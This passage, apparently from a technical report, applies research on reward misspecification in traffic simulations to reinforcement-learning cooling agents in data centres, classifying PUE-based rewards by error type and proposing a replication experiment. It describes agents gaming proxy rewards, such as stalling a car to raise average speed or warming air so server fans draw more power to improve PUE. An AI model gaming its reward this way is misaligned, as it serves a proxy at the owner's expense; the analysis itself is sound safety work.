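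The networks in these experiments were small, but this matters less for cooling than it might elsewhere, since cooling agents usually have small networks too. The well-behaved policy that Pan and colleagues trusted in the blocked-ramp task had a single hidden layer of four units, which is smaller than almost any network an engineer would choose for a cooling plant.

The size of the harm is harder to generalise from traffic to cooling. Traffic agents trained on the wrong reward did 25 times worse than the base policy. In the earlier example of a cooling agent rewarded for PUE, warmer air improved PUE from 1.43 to 1.36 while the site's power rose by only 1.4%. A stopped car can add to journey times for as long as the simulation runs, whereas limits on setpoints and equipment restrict what a cooling agent can do.

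Rewards related to PUE can fall under any of the three kinds of error, depending on what the owner wants:

| Reward | What the owner wants | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| Energy, with too large a penalty for overheating | Energy and overheating in the right proportion | Weights |
| PUE | Low total energy for the same computing work | Concept |
| PUE | Low energy and water use | Concept |
| Energy of the air-cooling units alone | Low energy use by the whole plant | Scope |
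| PUE during a winter trial | Low PUE over the year | Scope |

Leaving water use out of the reward counts as using the wrong concept, because Pan and colleagues classify a missing political cost that way. Replacing total energy with power usage effectiveness (PUE) closely resembles replacing journey time with average speed. Both proxies usually track the goal, but an agent can raise average speed by keeping a car waiting on the ramp, and it can improve PUE by making the fans inside the servers use more power.

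If the owner judges a composite reward by PUE alone, the reward's main fault is its weights, because the owner in effect gives overheating a weight of zero. Pan and colleagues tested four proxies with wrong weights, and three did no harm as networks grew. This fits the common case where PUE improves by less than the reward suggests. However, four proxies are too few to rely on, and one of those three did harm when training ran longer. Engineers could repeat the experiment cheaply on a simulated data centre by training networks of several sizes on one reward, saving each policy at intervals and measuring its PUE and rack temperatures.
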